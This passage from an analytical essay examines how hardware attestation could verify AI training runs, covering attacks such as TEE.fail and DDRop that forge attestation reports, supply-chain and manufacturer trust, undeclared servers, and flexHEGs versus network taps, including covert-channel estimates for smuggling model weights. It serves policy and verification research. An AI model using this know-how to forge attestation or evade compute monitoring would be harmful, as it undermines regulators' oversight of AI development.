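According to The Hacker News (2025), TEE.fail also uses the extracted keys to compromise confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs, which lets an attacker run AI workloads with no TEE protection. Because NVIDIA's protection depends on the CPU's, an auditor relying on attestation from both the CPU and the GPU could lose both at once.

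DDRop is even more relevant to auditors. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) started their own virtual machine with software of their choice and made its attestation report show the digest of a legitimate workload. The TDX module issued the report as valid. A company with this capability could promise to run model A, run model B instead, and still pass the check.

The attack works because these products encrypt memory without giving the processor a way to check that the data it reads is the latest version, a guarantee that De Meulemeester and colleagues call freshness. TDX has an optional stronger mode, which stores a 28-bit check value with each small block of memory. A random alteration would pass that check about once in 268 million attempts. But Intel calculates the value from the encrypted data, its address, a secret key and a mark of ownership, none of which shows when the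 processor wrote the data. The stronger mode prevented the researchers from tampering with other people's guests, but not from forging their own guest's report.

The manufacturers have responded mainly by saying that their products aren't meant to prevent these attacks. SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail, but according to SC Media, neither plans to issue mitigations. De Meulemeester and colleagues told both companies about DDRop before publishing it. A software update might not help much. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes that organisations endorse particular TEEs as a defence against physical attacks, traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way the processor encrypts memory and concludes that a fix requires new hardware. If so, servers already in use would remain vulnerable until they are retired.

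*TEE Anchor* also offers the best reply on behalf of existing products, which is that the attacker has to reach the machine, and guarded data centres make this difficult. How far that helps an auditor depends on whom the guards work for:

- **A firm that rents servers from an independent cloud provider** would need an accomplice on the provider's staff. The provider has its own reputation to protect, so the guards are a real obstacle.
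- **A firm that owns its data centre** employs the guards. It would still have to involve technicians, any of whom might talk to the regulator.
- **A state** can order a data-centre operator in its territory to give it access. De Meulemeester and colleagues include compelled access among the ways an attacker might reach a server.

Price will not deter any of them. The forbidden run in Shavit's example used about 314 GPUs, which would fill 40 servers at eight GPUs each. DDRop parts for all 40 would cost about $6,400, before labour. The only serious deterrent is the risk of discovery, which has fallen. Earlier attacks on DDR5 had to slow the memory down, which somebody might have noticed. De Meulemeester and colleagues' device runs at full speed and can be installed in minutes. An auditor could look for it by opening the servers, but an inspection announced well in advance would be weak evidence.

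Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building physical protection into the back of its silicon, which should make it harder to probe the inside of a chip. This might not stop attacks on the connection between the processor and separate memory modules, where all four attacks in the table take place.

The older version of SGX for personal computers resisted the kind of attack behind TEE.fail and Battering RAM because it encrypted the same data differently on every write. Manufacturers chose weaker protection for servers so that it could cover much larger memories. The recent attacks are therefore stronger evidence against current products and their compromises than against the idea of secure hardware.

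### The maker and the supply chain

A verifier accepts a processor's signature because the manufacturer has certified the key behind it. The manufacturer, or a government able to compel it, could certify a key that exists outside any genuine chip, or build a hidden function into the chips themselves. Nothing suggests that Intel, AMD or NVIDIA has done either, but a verifier would find either very difficult to rule out. Intel publishes thousands of pages on how its processors should behave, but not the complete circuits. An outsider can test a chip against the manual, but testing cannot rule out a function that responds only to a secret signal.

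Tampering can also happen after the chip leaves the factory. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention that somebody could plant a device or swap in a modified memory module while a server is in transit or being installed. The processor's attestation could then be false even if the processor is exactly as Intel designed it. An auditor therefore has to consider the whole server and its route to the data centre.

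In a domestic audit, the chip's maker is usually a third party. Intel has a commercial interest in pleasing a large customer but would risk far more by helping that customer deceive a regulator. This separation disappears when the audited company designs its own chips. If an auditor examined a model that Amazon ran on its Trainium accelerators, for example, Amazon itself would be vouching for the root of trust.

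For rival states, the hardest assumption to satisfy may be that both sides can trust the chip's manufacturer. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so a government that expects the United States to spy on it has reason to doubt their chips. The United States would have the same reason to doubt a processor from a rival's factory. Adding security features would not remove these doubts, because the manufacturer provides those too.

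### Machines that nobody declared

An auditor could have a complete, authentic trace from every server a company has declared and still miss a forbidden run on an undeclared server.

The run in Shavit's example occupies only about 0.3 per cent of the owner's chips, so an inventory that overlooked one server in 300 could miss it. Host traces make counting slightly harder because they come from the CPU. They may show that a program used GPUs, but they do not prove how many GPUs the company has or whether it later moved some to an untraced host.

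Even the link between a record and a particular machine is less secure than it appears. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol meant to show a client that it has a secure connection to a genuine TEE. An attacker could let the client check a legitimate server and then divert the connection to a different one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

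This weakness exists because attestation identifies software, not where it runs. In an audit, a company might use it to have a compliant server answer the auditor's checks while another server did the work. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses part of the problem by seeking assurance about which data centre a confidential virtual machine runs in. This could connect a record to a known building but could not reveal an unknown one. Stolen attestation keys would make the problem worse, because the holder could sign reports for machines that do not exist or do not run the declared software.

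Evidence about the number of chips has to come mainly from outside the chips. Shavit's scheme depends on tracking them from the factory to their owners, so that nobody can secretly build up a large stock. A domestic regulator can demand purchase records and electricity bills, compare them with the declared servers, and question staff under oath. A firm with 100,000 GPUs could perhaps still leave a few hundred undeclared, but it would need to falsify several kinds of records that other companies also hold.

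A state can keep such documents from foreign inspectors and may make its own chips. Its rival would have to rely on intelligence work, treaty inspections, or both instead, and better tracing would make almost no difference.

### Whether rivals need a chip they both trust

Researchers disagree about how to respond to these problems when verifying agreements between states. Petrie and colleagues would build better hardware called flexHEGs, which have sealed enclosures and openly designed guarantee processors. Cankaya, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would instead use network taps and repeated computation, so that the two sides never have to trust the same digital chip.

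The recent attacks defeated server TEEs, which protect large memories in separate modules and whose makers exclude sophisticated physical attacks from the threats they address. Purpose-built hardware such as a flexHEG would be designed on the assumption that its owner is hostile. An open design would reduce the need to trust the manufacturer, and a seal could reveal tampering even where it failed to prevent it. The guarantee processor's receipts could also cover every computation without an outsider repeating any of them.

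Cankaya draws on the same attacks. Researchers have defeated several generations of secure processors from well-funded companies for the price of a meal or a second-hand computer, so a state with a national laboratory should be able to do more. An open design would not fully solve this problem, because inspectors would still have to verify that each chip matches the design. FlexHEGs are also years away from widespread use, while taps are already used commercially, though not yet in a complete verification system.

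Under MIRI's arrangement, the separate computer systems release a verdict only if they agree, so a side that corrupts its own system can block a verdict but cannot produce a false one. A dishonest party can therefore stall the process and blame a technical fault. The verifier would at least know that it lacked a result, which is better than holding a forged report that looks genuine.

The arrangement still depends on physical security, and it would not close every hidden channel. At a kilobit per second, the limit Cankaya considers realistic, smuggling out the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model, stored as 16-bit numbers, would take about six and a half years. But the same channel could carry almost 11 megabytes a day, enough for thousands of pages of text. The limit would therefore protect well against someone secretly exporting a model, but much less well against someone secretly using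 one to produce short answers.

Both proposals need an accurate count of chips, because a sealed guarantee processor monitors only the chip beside it and a tap monitors only the cables where inspectors have installed one.

On present evidence, Cankaya's case is stronger for rival states in the near term, because they would not have to accept a type of hardware that researchers keep defeating. The argument for flexHEGs depends more on what could exist in the next decade. It would be much more persuasive if independent teams with full access to the design spent a few years attacking a finished prototype and could not defeat it.

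A regulator examining a domestic firm can set a lower standard. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 weaken Petrie and Aarne's argument that TEE logs may be enough for this purpose, because defeating the logs no longer takes a major effort. One technician with a $159 device might be able to do it on a single server. To deceive an auditor about a large deployment, though, the company would have to tamper with dozens or hundreds of servers and keep everyone involved quiet, while the regulator could arrive unannounced and open any of them.
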